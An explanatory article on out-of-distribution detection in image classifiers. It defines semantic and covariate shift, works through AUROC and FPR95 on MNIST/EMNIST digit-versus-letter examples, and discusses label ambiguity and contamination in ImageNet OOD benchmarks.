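# Semantic and covariate shift, and the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data

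## What are semantic shift and covariate shift, and how is a detector of them tested?

In machine learning, out-of-distribution detection deals with inputs unlike those a model was trained on. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers normally assume that later inputs will come from the same source as the training examples, but this assumption fails in two main ways. In semantic shift, an input belongs to a class that is not on the list, and in covariate shift, it belongs to a listed class but looks different from that class's training examples. A detector runs beside the classifier and flags the inputs that the classifier should not classify.

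MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels with pale strokes on a dark background. Suppose a network trained on MNIST receives three new images: an ordinary 7, a 7 in inverted colours (dark strokes on a pale background), and a handwritten letter K. The network has ten outputs, one per digit, so it will classify each image as a digit. It will probably get the ordinary 7 right, and it may or may not get the inverted 7 right. Both 7s have a correct answer among the ten outputs, but the K does not, so any digit the network gives for it will be wrong.

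In the standard notation, x is an input, y is its label, and the training examples come from a joint distribution P(x, y), called the training distribution. The labels here are the digits 0 to 9. The support of the distribution is the region of input space where it assigns probability, and digit images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible 784-pixel images. The ordinary 7 is in-distribution (ID) and the K is out-of-distribution (OOD). The inverted 7 is harder to place because it lies outside the support of the training images but has a label from the training set. In the widely used survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Yang, Zhou and colleagues hold that "distribution" should refer to the labels for most tasks, which makes the inverted 7 ID. Other researchers count both kinds of shift as OOD.

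### The definitions and where they came from

Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between training and test, while the relation between input and label, P(y|x), stays fixed. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. For the inverted 7, P(y|x) stays fixed in the sense that a person would label the image by the same rule as before. MNIST contains no inverted digits, so the training data alone do not determine P(y|x) there, and the network may have learned a quite different rule.

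Semantic shift means the new inputs carry labels from outside the training label set, so the two label sets are disjoint. Yang and colleagues also write this as a change in P(y), but that condition alone would be too weak, because P(y) changes whenever a batch of envelopes contains more 7s than usual. The definition therefore depends on the label sets being disjoint. In practice, a stream of inputs mixes digits and letters, and the definition applies to the letters.

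The two shifts can occur together or separately. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as orthogonal axes, with semantic shift changing the attributes that determine an image's category and covariate shift changing those that can vary without affecting it. If the training images include no Ks and no inverted colours, a K in inverted colours differs from them on both axes.

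Two other shifts have similar names. In label shift, or prior probability shift, the classes change in frequency but keep their appearance, so P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. The batch of envelopes with many 7s is an example. In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. A single stroke with a hook at the top may be a 7 to an American reader and a 1 to a German one, so the correct label for the same image can change when a classifier trained in one country is used in the other.

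The arrival of the letter K is formally an extreme case of label shift, in which a class's probability rises from zero, but describing it that way doesn't help much. The usual correction for label shift keeps what the model learned about how each class looks and replaces the old class frequencies with new ones. A digit classifier has learned nothing about how a K looks, so it has no K class to reweight.

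Most of this vocabulary comes from statistics. Hidetoshi Shimodaira defined covariate shift in 2000, and Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, introduced "dataset shift" for any case in which the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and test. Definitions still conflicted in 2012, when Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found one published definition of covariate shift that required P(y|x) to change and others that required it to stay the same. They adopted the definition given above and restricted it to problems in which the input causes the label. This excludes medical diagnosis, since the disease causes the symptoms, and arguably handwriting recognition, since the writer chooses a digit before making any marks. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the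 2009 book uses a separate term, domain shift, for changes in how the data are measured, and that term probably fits the inverted 7 better. Researchers on image classifiers mostly ignore these distinctions and call a change of appearance covariate shift whatever its cause.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel asked only whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data, and their experiments covered both semantic and covariate shift. They tested a digit classifier on letters, which is semantic shift, and a film-review sentiment classifier on product reviews, which is covariate shift because the positive and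 negative labels still applied. The narrower reading, in which "out-of-distribution" means from a new class, became dominant later.

### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

A detector computes a numerical score s(x) for each input x. It accepts x as in-distribution if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold, and rejects x otherwise. Some papers use a score that is higher for less familiar inputs, which only reverses the inequality.

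Where to put τ depends on how costly each kind of mistake is, so researchers usually compare detectors with measures that do not commit to one application's threshold. Suppose a detector gives these scores to five digits and five letters:

| Inputs | Scores |
| --- | --- |
| Digits (ID) | 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.62 |
| Letters (OOD) | 0.95, 0.88, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as τ varies. It also equals the probability that a random digit scores above a random letter, with ties counting half, which is easier to compute by hand. There are 25 digit-letter pairs. The digits at 0.99 and 0.97 each score above all five letters, the digit at 0.93 scores above four, the digit at 0.88 scores above three and ties with one, and the digit at 0.62 scores above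 three. The AUROC is therefore (5 + 5 + 4 + 3.5 + 3) / 25 = 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five digits, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so τ drops to 0.62. It then also accepts the letters that score 0.95 and 0.88, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

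FPR95 depends heavily on the few lowest-scoring ID inputs. If the sloppiest digit had scored 0.35 instead of 0.62, AUROC would fall from 0.82 to 0.74, but FPR95 would double to 80%. If a paper treats the OOD inputs as the positive group, AUROC stays the same, but FPR95 becomes the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs.

Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 40% receives 1,000 digits and 10 letters. At the FPR95 threshold, it rejects 50 digits and 6 letters, so nearly nine in ten of the inputs it rejects are digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve because it does depend on these proportions.

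### Five common scores

The five scores below are all post-hoc, meaning they need only an already trained classifier. Three of them use the logits, the raw numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$ that the network's last layer produces for its C classes.

Maximum softmax probability is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and the score is the largest of them:

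$$s(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Maximum logit skips the softmax normalisation and takes $s(x) = \max_c f_c(x)$. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* because a classifier with hundreds of classes spreads its probability over similar classes, so an in-distribution image can get a low softmax score just because its exact class is hard to determine. Using the maximum logit instead of the softmax score raised average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, but only from 90.08% to 90.22% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

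The energy of an input $x$ is $E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$, where $f_c(x)$ is the logit for class $c$. Low energy counts as in-distribution, so the score is $-E(x)$. This score behaves like a smoothed maximum logit, with every class contributing a little.

A classifier with two classes shows how these three scores differ. Suppose one input has logits 12 and 11, and another has logits 2 and 1. Softmax depends only on the gap between logits, so both inputs get a maximum softmax probability of 0.73. Their maximum logits are 12 and 2, and their negative energies are about 12.3 and 2.3. If unfamiliar inputs tend to produce small logits for every class, the maximum logit and negative energy can detect that, but the maximum softmax probability cannot.

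The remaining two scores use the feature vector $z(x)$, which the network computes just before its final classification layer. The Mahalanobis score measures how far $z(x)$ lies from the nearest class mean $\mu_c$, with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ estimated from the training features:

$$s(x) = -\min_c \, (z(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training features vary little.

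The nearest-neighbour score is $s(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$, where $z_{(k)}$ is the k-th closest training feature vector to $z(x)$. It makes no assumption about the shape of the classes in feature space, but the detector has to store the training features and search through them.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Researchers call OOD inputs near if they closely resemble the training data and far if they do not. For a digit classifier, other handwritten characters are near and photographs or random noise are far. There is no agreed cutoff between the two, but near-OOD inputs should be harder to detect. Some of Hendrycks and Gimpel's results fit this. They trained a part-of-speech tagger on Wall Street Journal text and used maximum softmax probability to detect OOD text. The AUROC was 80% on tweets but only 61% on weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

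Their digit classifier, a small fully connected network with a test error of 1.69%, gave a less tidy picture:

| OOD inputs shown to the digit classifier | AUROC | Mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 96% | 86% |
| Black-and-white photographs (CIFAR-10) | 95% | 87% |
| Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| Typeface characters (notMNIST) | 85% | 92% |

The handwritten characters, which a person would surely call the nearest of the four to digits, were the easiest to separate from them. Gaussian noise was harder to separate than either handwriting or photographs. These results come from one small network from 2016, so the exact order should not carry much weight. They still show that "near" and "far" describe how similar the data look to people, which need not match how hard the data are to separate with a particular score.

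The confidence column also shows why researchers grade detectors on how well they rank inputs. The network's mean confidence on characters that are not digits is 86%, which is badly wrong as a probability. The AUROC is still 96% because the network gave most real digits even higher confidence.

### Why the two shifts call for opposite responses

The detector should reject the K, because any answer the classifier gives will be wrong. The inverted 7 has a correct answer within the label set, and a good digit classifier should find it. Yang and colleagues therefore ask a model to detect semantic shift while staying robust to covariate shift. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define the goal as minimising the sum of the risks under the two shifts. By this standard, a detector that flagged every departure from the training images would be bad, even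 with an AUROC of 1 on letters, because it would also reject every inverted digit that the classifier could have read.

Yang and colleagues accept, however, that in high-risk work such as medical image classification, a model may be right to reject anything that deviates from its training distribution. A familiar object at night may also be worth flagging if the classifier is less accurate in the dark. If a network cannot read inverted digits, it is better for it to reject them than to misread them. The demand for robustness assumes that the classifier can generalise to the new appearance, and this needs to be checked for each classifier.

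To accept the inverted 7 and reject the K using a single score and a single threshold, a detector must score both the ordinary 7 and the inverted 7 above τ and the K below it. A high AUROC for digits against letters does not guarantee this, because the calculation leaves out inverted digits. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran several detectors on a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that the scores of altered CIFAR-10 images and images from new classes both moved away from the ID scores but overlapped heavily with each other. If an inverted 7 and a K receive the same score, the detector cannot accept one and reject the other at any value of τ.

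## Does a new class guarantee that the two sets do not overlap?

When a detector gives an inverted 7 and a K the same score, the detector may be at fault. The images could still belong to separate sets, and for new classes there is an argument that they must. No character is both a digit and a letter, so no image of a digit is also an image of a letter, and some rule must distinguish every letter from every digit. If so, whenever a detector accepts a letter, a better detector could have rejected it without rejecting any digits.

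### The argument and its premise

Suppose every image $x$ has exactly one correct label, $g(x)$. Let $D$ be the set of digit labels and $L$ the set of letter labels. The digit images are $A = \{x : g(x) \in D\}$, and the letter images are $B = \{x : g(x) \in L\}$. An image in both $A$ and $B$ would need a label in both $D$ and $L$. No such label exists, so $A$ and $B$ do not overlap.

The argument is valid however similar the images look and however many pixels they have. It doesn't help much with building a detector, though, because it shows that a dividing rule exists without supplying one. The rule is $g$ itself, and training a network only on digits gives it examples of $g$ only on $A$.

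The argument is weak because it assumes that each image has exactly one correct label. This requires P(y|x) to be 0 or 1 for every image and every label, which isn't true of handwriting. A circle on an envelope may be a zero or a capital O, and a plain vertical stroke may be a 1, a capital I or a lowercase l. Many old typewriters had no key for 1, so typists used the lowercase l and the two characters were identical. The correct label depends on which character the writer meant, and the pixels do not record that.

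The label sets are still disjoint in these cases, since the digit zero is not a letter. But the supports overlap, because the same circle has positive probability among both digits and letters.

Designers can keep the digit 0 and the letter O from overlapping only by changing the problem. They can give the detector the rest of the line instead of a single character, since a circle between two digits is very likely a zero. They can also ban ambiguous characters, which is why vehicle identification numbers leave out I, O and Q. Or they can define classes by shape and put 0 and O in the same class, but then the letter O is no longer a new class.

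### The best possible detector when O looks like 0

How much does this overlap cost? Take ten equally common digits and 26 equally common letters. Suppose that everyone draws O exactly like 0 and I exactly like 1, and that all the other characters are distinguishable. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score beats one that ranks each shape by how much more common it is among digits than among letters:

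| Shape | Share of digits | Share of letters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 9 | 80% | 0% | infinite |
| Circle or plain stroke | 20% | 7.7% | 2.6 |
| The other 24 letters | 0% | 92.3% | 0 |

This ideal score ranks a random digit above a random letter unless the digit is a 0 or 1 and the letter is an O or I, which happens in 0.2 × 2/26 of all pairs. In those pairs it does no better than a coin toss. (It could rank circles above strokes, but whatever it gained on 0s against Is it would lose on 1s against Os.) The best AUROC is therefore

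$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.2 \times \frac{2}{26} \approx 0.992$$

FPR95 requires the detector to accept 95% of the digits. The digits 2 to 9 make up 80%, so it must also accept three quarters of the 0s and 1s. That means accepting three quarters of the Os and Is too, so the best FPR95 is 0.75 × 2/26, or about 5.8%. This assumes the detector can split the circles by some irrelevant detail such as slant. If all circles and strokes get the same score, it has to accept all of them, and FPR95 rises to 7.7%.

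Despite an AUROC of 0.992, the detector cannot distinguish the letters O and I from the digits 0 and 1. Any threshold that accepts every 0 and 1 also accepts every O and I, and a threshold that rejects every O and I also rejects a fifth of all digits. On circles and strokes alone, the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

How often this overlap causes errors depends on how common letters are. If digits and letters are equally common, a circle is a zero 72% of the time, so a system that reads every circle as a zero is wrong more than a quarter of the time. If only one character in a hundred is a letter, a circle is a zero 99.6% of the time, and it is sensible to accept it as a zero despite the occasional error.

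The calculation extends to other look-alikes. If $k$ digits each have an identical twin among the letters, the best AUROC is $1 - k^2/520$ and the best FPR95 is $(k - 0.5)/26$. In careless handwriting, Z and 2, S and 5, B and 8, G and 6, and q and 9 might also look identical. With all seven pairs identical, the best AUROC would be 0.906 and the best FPR95 25%. Most people usually write most of these pairs differently, so the real ceiling on AUROC should be higher.

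An average can easily hide this kind of failure. *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2025), for example, describes a small network that sorts handwritten letters into 26 classes. The AUROC for a letter measures how well the network ranks that letter's images above all the others. It averages 0.998 across the alphabet, and even I and L, which are involved in the network's most common errors, reach about 0.992. Yet the network labels only 92.5% of the images correctly. The AUROC would be high even if the network could not tell I from L. If the two were identical and all other letters were separable, the AUROC for I would still be 1 − 0.5/25 = 0.98, because L is only one of the 25 classes that I is compared with.

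### Where the digits and letters come from

MNIST's digits come from a collection that also contains letters, so the letters are a convenient test for a digit classifier. NIST (1995), the US standards agency, published the full collection as Special Database 19, with about 810,000 images of single characters from 3,600 writers. The writers filled in forms with separate fields for digits, capitals and lowercase letters, and people checked the labels by hand. A circle was therefore presumably labelled as a digit or a letter according to its field. A checker could catch a K in a digit field, but would have no reason to correct the label of a zero that looked exactly like an O.

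An earlier NIST release contains 223,125 digits and about 90,000 letters, written by the same 2,100 people on the same kind of form. Going from the digits to the letters is close to a pure semantic shift, because only the characters change.

Much of this purity disappears by the time the images reach a classifier. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed the exact procedure, since lost, that MNIST's creators used to process the digits. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then placed its centre of gravity at the centre of a 28 by 28 frame. Their code also left faint periodic patterns inside thick strokes, and a rounding error put the average digit half a pixel off centre.

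Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017), in *EMNIST*, converted the whole of Special Database 19 to MNIST's format, but by a different process from MNIST's own. They blurred each character slightly, cropped it, and scaled it to fill as much of the 28 by 28 frame as possible. EMNIST letters are therefore usually bigger than MNIST digits, and a detector that responded only to size could separate the two datasets fairly well without having learned anything about classes. EMNIST also contains digits converted in the same way as its letters. A detector that responds to class should accept those digits and reject the letters.

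When Cohen and colleagues tested their classifiers on digits and letters together, the classifiers most often confused lowercase l, the digit 1 and lowercase i. On letters alone, they most often confused I with L and G with Q. Cohen and colleagues left digits out of the EMNIST Letters set, which researchers now use as unfamiliar input for digit classifiers, mainly because including them made the confusions worse.

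They also merged the capital and lowercase forms of each letter into one class, which gives 26 equally common classes, as in the calculation above. On this set, one of their networks got 95.8% of the Os right, the best result for any letter, and only 65.5% of the Gs. So O is easy to recognise when zero is not an option. Similarly, people recognise essentially all the digits in MNIST, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). But a reader who knows that every image is a digit never has to consider whether a circle is an O.

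How much the supports overlap depends on what information the conversion keeps. Cohen and colleagues point out that rescaling removes information about a character's size relative to its neighbours. A small o and a tall zero are easy to tell apart on the original form, but they may look the same once both fill the frame. A character can therefore have one correct label on the page but more than one as a 28 by 28 crop.

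Overlap is a property of the distributions, and a finite sample can only suggest it. Finding no identical images in the two datasets would prove very little, because images almost never repeat exactly, even within a class. Yadav and Bottou found exactly three duplicate digits in the entire NIST collection. Nearly every 0 differs from every other 0, so failing to find an identical O is weak evidence that the two classes don't overlap.

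### How digit classifiers score letters

The most detailed results come from Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein's *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). They trained convolutional networks on MNIST, tested them on the 20,800 test images of EMNIST Letters, and used the maximum softmax probability, or confidence, as the detector score. Their plain network classified 99.4% of MNIST's test digits correctly. Its AUROC was 88.0% on letters, compared with 98.0% on images of clothing, 98.8% on greyscale photographs and 99.1% on uniform noise.

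Bitterwolf and colleagues compared this network with others whose training also included 50 million small photographs as examples of unfamiliar input. None of the networks trained on letters. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the ten digits when given a photograph. ACET searches for the slightly altered version of each photograph that gets the highest confidence, and trains the network to give that version low confidence too. GOOD, their own method, calculates an upper limit on the network's confidence anywhere within a fixed distance of the photograph and trains the network to lower that limit.

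| Training method | AUROC on letters | Mean confidence on letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 88.0% | 91.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 92.7% | 87.9% |
| ACET | 95.9% | 75.0% |
| GOOD | 99.0% | 27.1% |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%. The GOOD network's mean confidence on real digits was 98.4%, so it was much less confident on most letters than on digits, while the plain network was nearly as confident on a typical letter as on a digit. The GOOD network was slightly less accurate on digits, at 98.7% compared with 99.4% for the plain network.

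Bitterwolf and colleagues write that an AUROC of 100% "should not be expected", because even people cannot tell some letters, like i and l, from digits. Their best result, 99.0%, is close to the 99.2% ceiling calculated above, but that calculation was a simplification and the match is probably a coincidence. Since one detector reaches 99.0%, overlap can lower the best possible AUROC on these particular images by at most one percentage point. The plain network falls 12 points short of 100%, so at least 11 of those points are due to the network and its score. Overlap could lower the AUROC more if the letters and digits had gone through the same conversion.

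The confidence on individual letters partly fits the idea that letters that look like digits cause the remaining errors. The GOOD network was most confident on i and l, which often look like a 1. But its confidence was generally low on o, even though people often can't tell an o from a 0, and surprisingly high on y. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the network uses different features from the ones people use.

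The low confidence on o is a bit suspicious. A network can only separate o from 0 if the images differ. People may draw the letter rounder than the digit, which would be a real difference between the classes. But MNIST's zeros fit into a 20-pixel box, while EMNIST's letters nearly fill the frame, so the network may also be using size. The random shifts that Bitterwolf and colleagues applied to the training images would not have hidden the size difference, because they move a digit without resizing it. If the network does use size, some of the 99.0% comes from detecting a covariate shift.

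Results on the same letters vary considerably with the network and training procedure. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports three scores for an MNIST classifier, with AUROCs on EMNIST letters between 93.6% and 95.0%, all well above that of Bitterwolf and colleagues' plain network. The FPR95 was between 22% and 28%, equivalent to accepting every image of six or seven of the 26 letters. Two letters that look exactly like digits would account for only 5.8%.

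The same experiments included Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Two of the three scores separated these characters from digits perfectly, while the third reached only 84.5%. So the description "handwritten characters" is too broad to predict how hard the test will be.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) makes the letter only part of the input. Its model reads a mosaic of four MNIST digits as a single number. When an EMNIST letter replaced one of the digits, the AUROC ranged from about 0.71 to 0.90, depending on the measure of uncertainty. Even the highest score is well below the 99.0% from 2020, though the tasks are too different to compare directly. The other three digits in each mosaic are still familiar, which probably makes the letter easier to miss.

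### Disjoint sets can still touch

If the premise holds and every image has one correct label, then no digit image is a letter image, but this does not guarantee any distance between the two sets.

If we count a 0 with a tail of any length at its lower right as a Q, then no image is both a 0 and a Q. But a Q can be arbitrarily close to a 0, because its tail can be arbitrarily short. The same happens between digits if a classifier's training set includes 0s but leaves out 6s. Gradually lengthening the stroke at the top of a 0 and shrinking the loop turns it into a 6, and at some point the image changes from a known class to a new one.

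The support of a distribution is usually defined as a closed set, which includes its boundary. If people draw Qs with arbitrarily short tails, the support of the Qs includes the circle with no tail, even though nobody draws a Q that way. That circle is also in the support of the 0s, so the two sets of images can be disjoint while their supports share a point.

On a computer, the distance between the two sets is never exactly zero, because two different images must differ by at least one grey level in one pixel. But this gap is too small to serve as a safety margin. If tail lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 10 pixels and the scanner loses any tail shorter than half a pixel, 5% of the Qs are recorded as 0s. Any blur or noise in the measurement makes sets that were only touching overlap.

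The lack of a margin also limits the detector score. Suppose that the score never changes faster than a fixed rate $K$ as the image changes:

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le K \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

If the images of a 0 and a Q are less than $\delta / K$ apart, their scores differ by less than $\delta$. A steeper score can separate closer pairs, but it also changes more with small variations in ink and scanning.

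A gap between two classes exists only if every gradual path from one to the other passes through images that belong to neither. Whether a path does so can depend on how it is made. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) describes a test that blends one digit into another pixel by pixel. The halfway image is a faint copy of both digits, unlike anything a person would write, and the networks became less certain near the midpoint. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses Ambiguous-MNIST, a set made with a variational autoencoder, which is a network that compresses images into short codes and rebuilds images from them. Mixing the codes of two digits produces an image that looks like a single character that could be either digit.

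The two works also classify their halfway images differently. The pixel blends count as OOD, while the ambiguous digits count as ID, and models train on them together with ordinary MNIST. Both choices seem reasonable, because a blend of two overlaid images is not a digit, but a digit classifier has to expect handwriting that falls between a 4 and a 9.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured something close to a margin for their detectors. They let an attacker change each pixel of an unfamiliar image by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise the network's confidence. On greyscale photographs, the AUROC of the GOOD network fell only from 100.0% to 99.9%. On letters, it fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, which is hardly better than chance. Changes of this size are visible, but a person could usually still read the letter, so the experiment measures the distance to the detector's boundary, not the true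 one. Still, the result shows that a detector can separate letters from digits almost perfectly while leaving a very small margin between them.

### Separate sets without a new class

The disjointness argument assumes only that no image can have two of the labels, which need not be the classifier's own. It also holds with "photograph" and "pencil sketch" in place of "digit" and "letter", and then shows that no photograph is a sketch. If a classifier learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs, every sketch of a dog is outside its training support, although "dog" is one of its two classes. The inverted 7 is another example, since no image has both a pale and a dark background.

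So covariate shift can separate two sets as completely as a new class can, and finding a gap between the training images and a new batch does not tell anyone which of the two has happened. All four combinations occur:

| | Supports overlap | Supports do not overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New class | O shown to a digit classifier | K shown to a digit classifier |
| Known class | British patients, model trained on Americans | Inverted 7, sketch of a dog |

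In *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021), Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues trained a network on American men with prostate cancer to predict whether the disease would kill them, then applied it to British patients. The possible labels were the same in both countries, but the British patients were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease.

Crabbé and colleagues score a new patient by the distance between the patient's feature vector and the closest weighted average of feature vectors from a reference group of Americans. They mixed 100 American and 100 British patients and sorted them by this distance. The British patients tended to have the largest distances, and the score identified them more reliably than nearest-neighbour averages did. It did not rank every British patient above every American, because some of the Americans resembled British patients.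 A medical record does not fully determine a patient's country, just as the circle did not fully determine what its writer intended.

Crabbé and colleagues also tested the same distance on EMNIST letters, using a model trained on MNIST digits. The distance can therefore be large for a letter, which belongs to none of the model's classes, or for an older patient whose correct label is one of the model's classes. A doctor cannot tell from the distance alone whether a patient has an unusual age or a disease the model has never seen.

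## How different must a class be to count as new?

A disease that is missing from a model's training data may be a subtype of one that is included. If the model's labels include only "prostate cancer", a rare form of prostate cancer could count as a new class or as an unusual member of an existing one. This problem rarely comes up when the known classes are digits and the new ones are letters, because a letter is not a kind of digit. It comes up often with photographs, since the names of everyday things overlap and one photograph can show several of them.

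Most of the examples come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general terms to specific ones. Researchers usually train classifiers on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and often take unfamiliar images from the rest of ImageNet-21K, the full collection of about 21,000 classes.

### Where labels mislead

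ImageNet-O, a set of images meant to be unfamiliar, includes pictures of pastry dough, although "dough" is a class in ImageNet-1K. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give this as an example of semantic ambiguity. The label sets look disjoint because the two names differ, but pastry dough is a kind of dough. A classifier that labels such a picture "dough" is therefore right, yet the benchmark counts its confidence as a mistake.

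The known class can also be the narrower one. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of corn, a known class, and food, a supposedly new one. A photograph labelled "food" might show corn or soup, so we can't tell from the label whether the picture is unfamiliar. The WordNet tree helps to find such pairs, but it has gaps. For example, it does not place "herbivore" above "cattle", although some herbivore pictures show cattle.

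Other pairs are different things that look almost identical. A viola is bigger than a violin, but as with the rescaled o and zero, people can hardly tell them apart in a photograph unless it shows both. This leads to labelling errors, so some of the "violins" in a training set may be violas.

Sometimes an image's label is correct but incomplete. An aqualung is a breathing apparatus for divers, and nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver wearing it. Such a picture has two correct labels, "scuba diver", which is a known class, and "aqualung", which is not. The argument that new classes cannot overlap with old ones does not cover this case, because it depends on each image having only one correct label.

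A hard case is a cat shown to a classifier trained to sort photographs into dogs and vehicles. "Cat" is a new label, but the rule "animal or vehicle" fits every training image as well as "dog or vehicle" does, so the network may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. Yang and colleagues point out that the cat could then count as a covariate shift, because it is an animal with an unfamiliar appearance. Since the training images fit both rules, whether the cat counts as new depends on what the classifier is for. Labelling a cat "dog" is an error if the classifier opens a dog door, but it is acceptable if the classifier only has to tell a driver whether something on the road is alive.

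### How much benchmark data is mislabelled

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, measured how often supposedly unfamiliar images show something familiar. They count an image as OOD only if no object from a known class appears anywhere in it, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of the benchmarks most commonly used with ImageNet-1K, and left out the images they could not decide on. These are some of their results:

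| Benchmark | Contents | Images showing a known class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Living things from 1,316 species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | Other ImageNet-21K classes | 41.6% |
| Textures | Objects with distinctive patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Other ImageNet-21K classes, chosen to fool a classifier | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Images that people had labelled as unfamiliar | 4.9% |
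| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

*ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) cites Bitterwolf and colleagues' estimate of a "semantic overlap of almost 60%" between Places and ImageNet. The number is correct, but the wording could suggest that 60% of the classes overlap, when the audit counted images. The Places benchmark has 50 scene classes, which its creators chose because they supposedly did not occur in ImageNet-1K. Some of them do match a known class, since a hayfield contains hay and a cornfield contains corn. In other classes, the known object just tends to appear in the picture. The underwater scenes, for instance, mostly show coral reefs or scuba divers.

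The figure also depends on how we count the undecided images, which made up 6.7% of the Places sample. It would fall to 55.5% if they were all counted as unfamiliar and rise to about 62% if they were all counted as familiar. Sampling error is about five points either way, so it is fairly safe to say that more than half of the Places images show a known class.

Contamination on this scale makes the benchmark's scores hard to interpret, because even a flawless detector would look mediocre. Suppose a detector rejects every really new image and scores images with hidden known objects just like ordinary ImageNet photographs. At the FPR95 threshold, it accepts 95% of the contaminated images, so its FPR95 on Places is 0.95 × 0.595, or about 57%. Its AUROC is 0.405 + 0.5 × 0.595, or about 0.70.

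A weaker classifier can get a better result than a stronger one. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a picture of a flying fox, a new class, with oranges, a known class, in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges with enough confidence to accept the picture, which the benchmark counted as an error. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but was credited with a success because its confidence was low enough to reject the picture.

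When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Places sample, the strong network's FPR95 fell by 19.6 points with maximum softmax probability and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis score. The contamination had therefore made both detectors look worse than they were and hidden part of the difference between them. Adaloglou and colleagues report that researchers still widely use the group of benchmarks that includes Places.

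### What it takes to build a clean benchmark

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image themselves. They argue that nobody can automate this step, because a program that could reliably find the contaminated images would be the detector the benchmark is supposed to test.

They decided that a Sumatran orangutan could not count as new, because the ImageNet label for orangutans includes the everyday word as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species. They did count the northern elephant seal as new, although ImageNet-1K has a class for sea lions, partly because sea lions have external ears and elephant seals do not. Both decisions are reasonable, but someone who wanted to tell the two species of orangutan apart would have to count the Sumatran as new.

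A small difference between classes can be visible in the images. On NINCO, the best detector accepted 98% of the pictures of Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, and its classifier often mistook them for sea lions. But a network trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, labelled 92% of the pictures as fur seals. The pictures contain enough information to separate the two animals, but a network is unlikely to learn to use it unless its training labels separate them too.

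Yang and colleagues removed ambiguous classes more aggressively in their own benchmark, ImageNet-OOD. They started with the classes of ImageNet-21K and removed every class above or below a known one in WordNet. To deal with cases like the cat, they worked out the most general rule that would still separate the 1,000 known classes, and removed whatever fell under it. They also removed everything under "organism", because WordNet's categories for living things are inconsistent. Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing among the remaining classes by hand and another six looking for mislabelled images.

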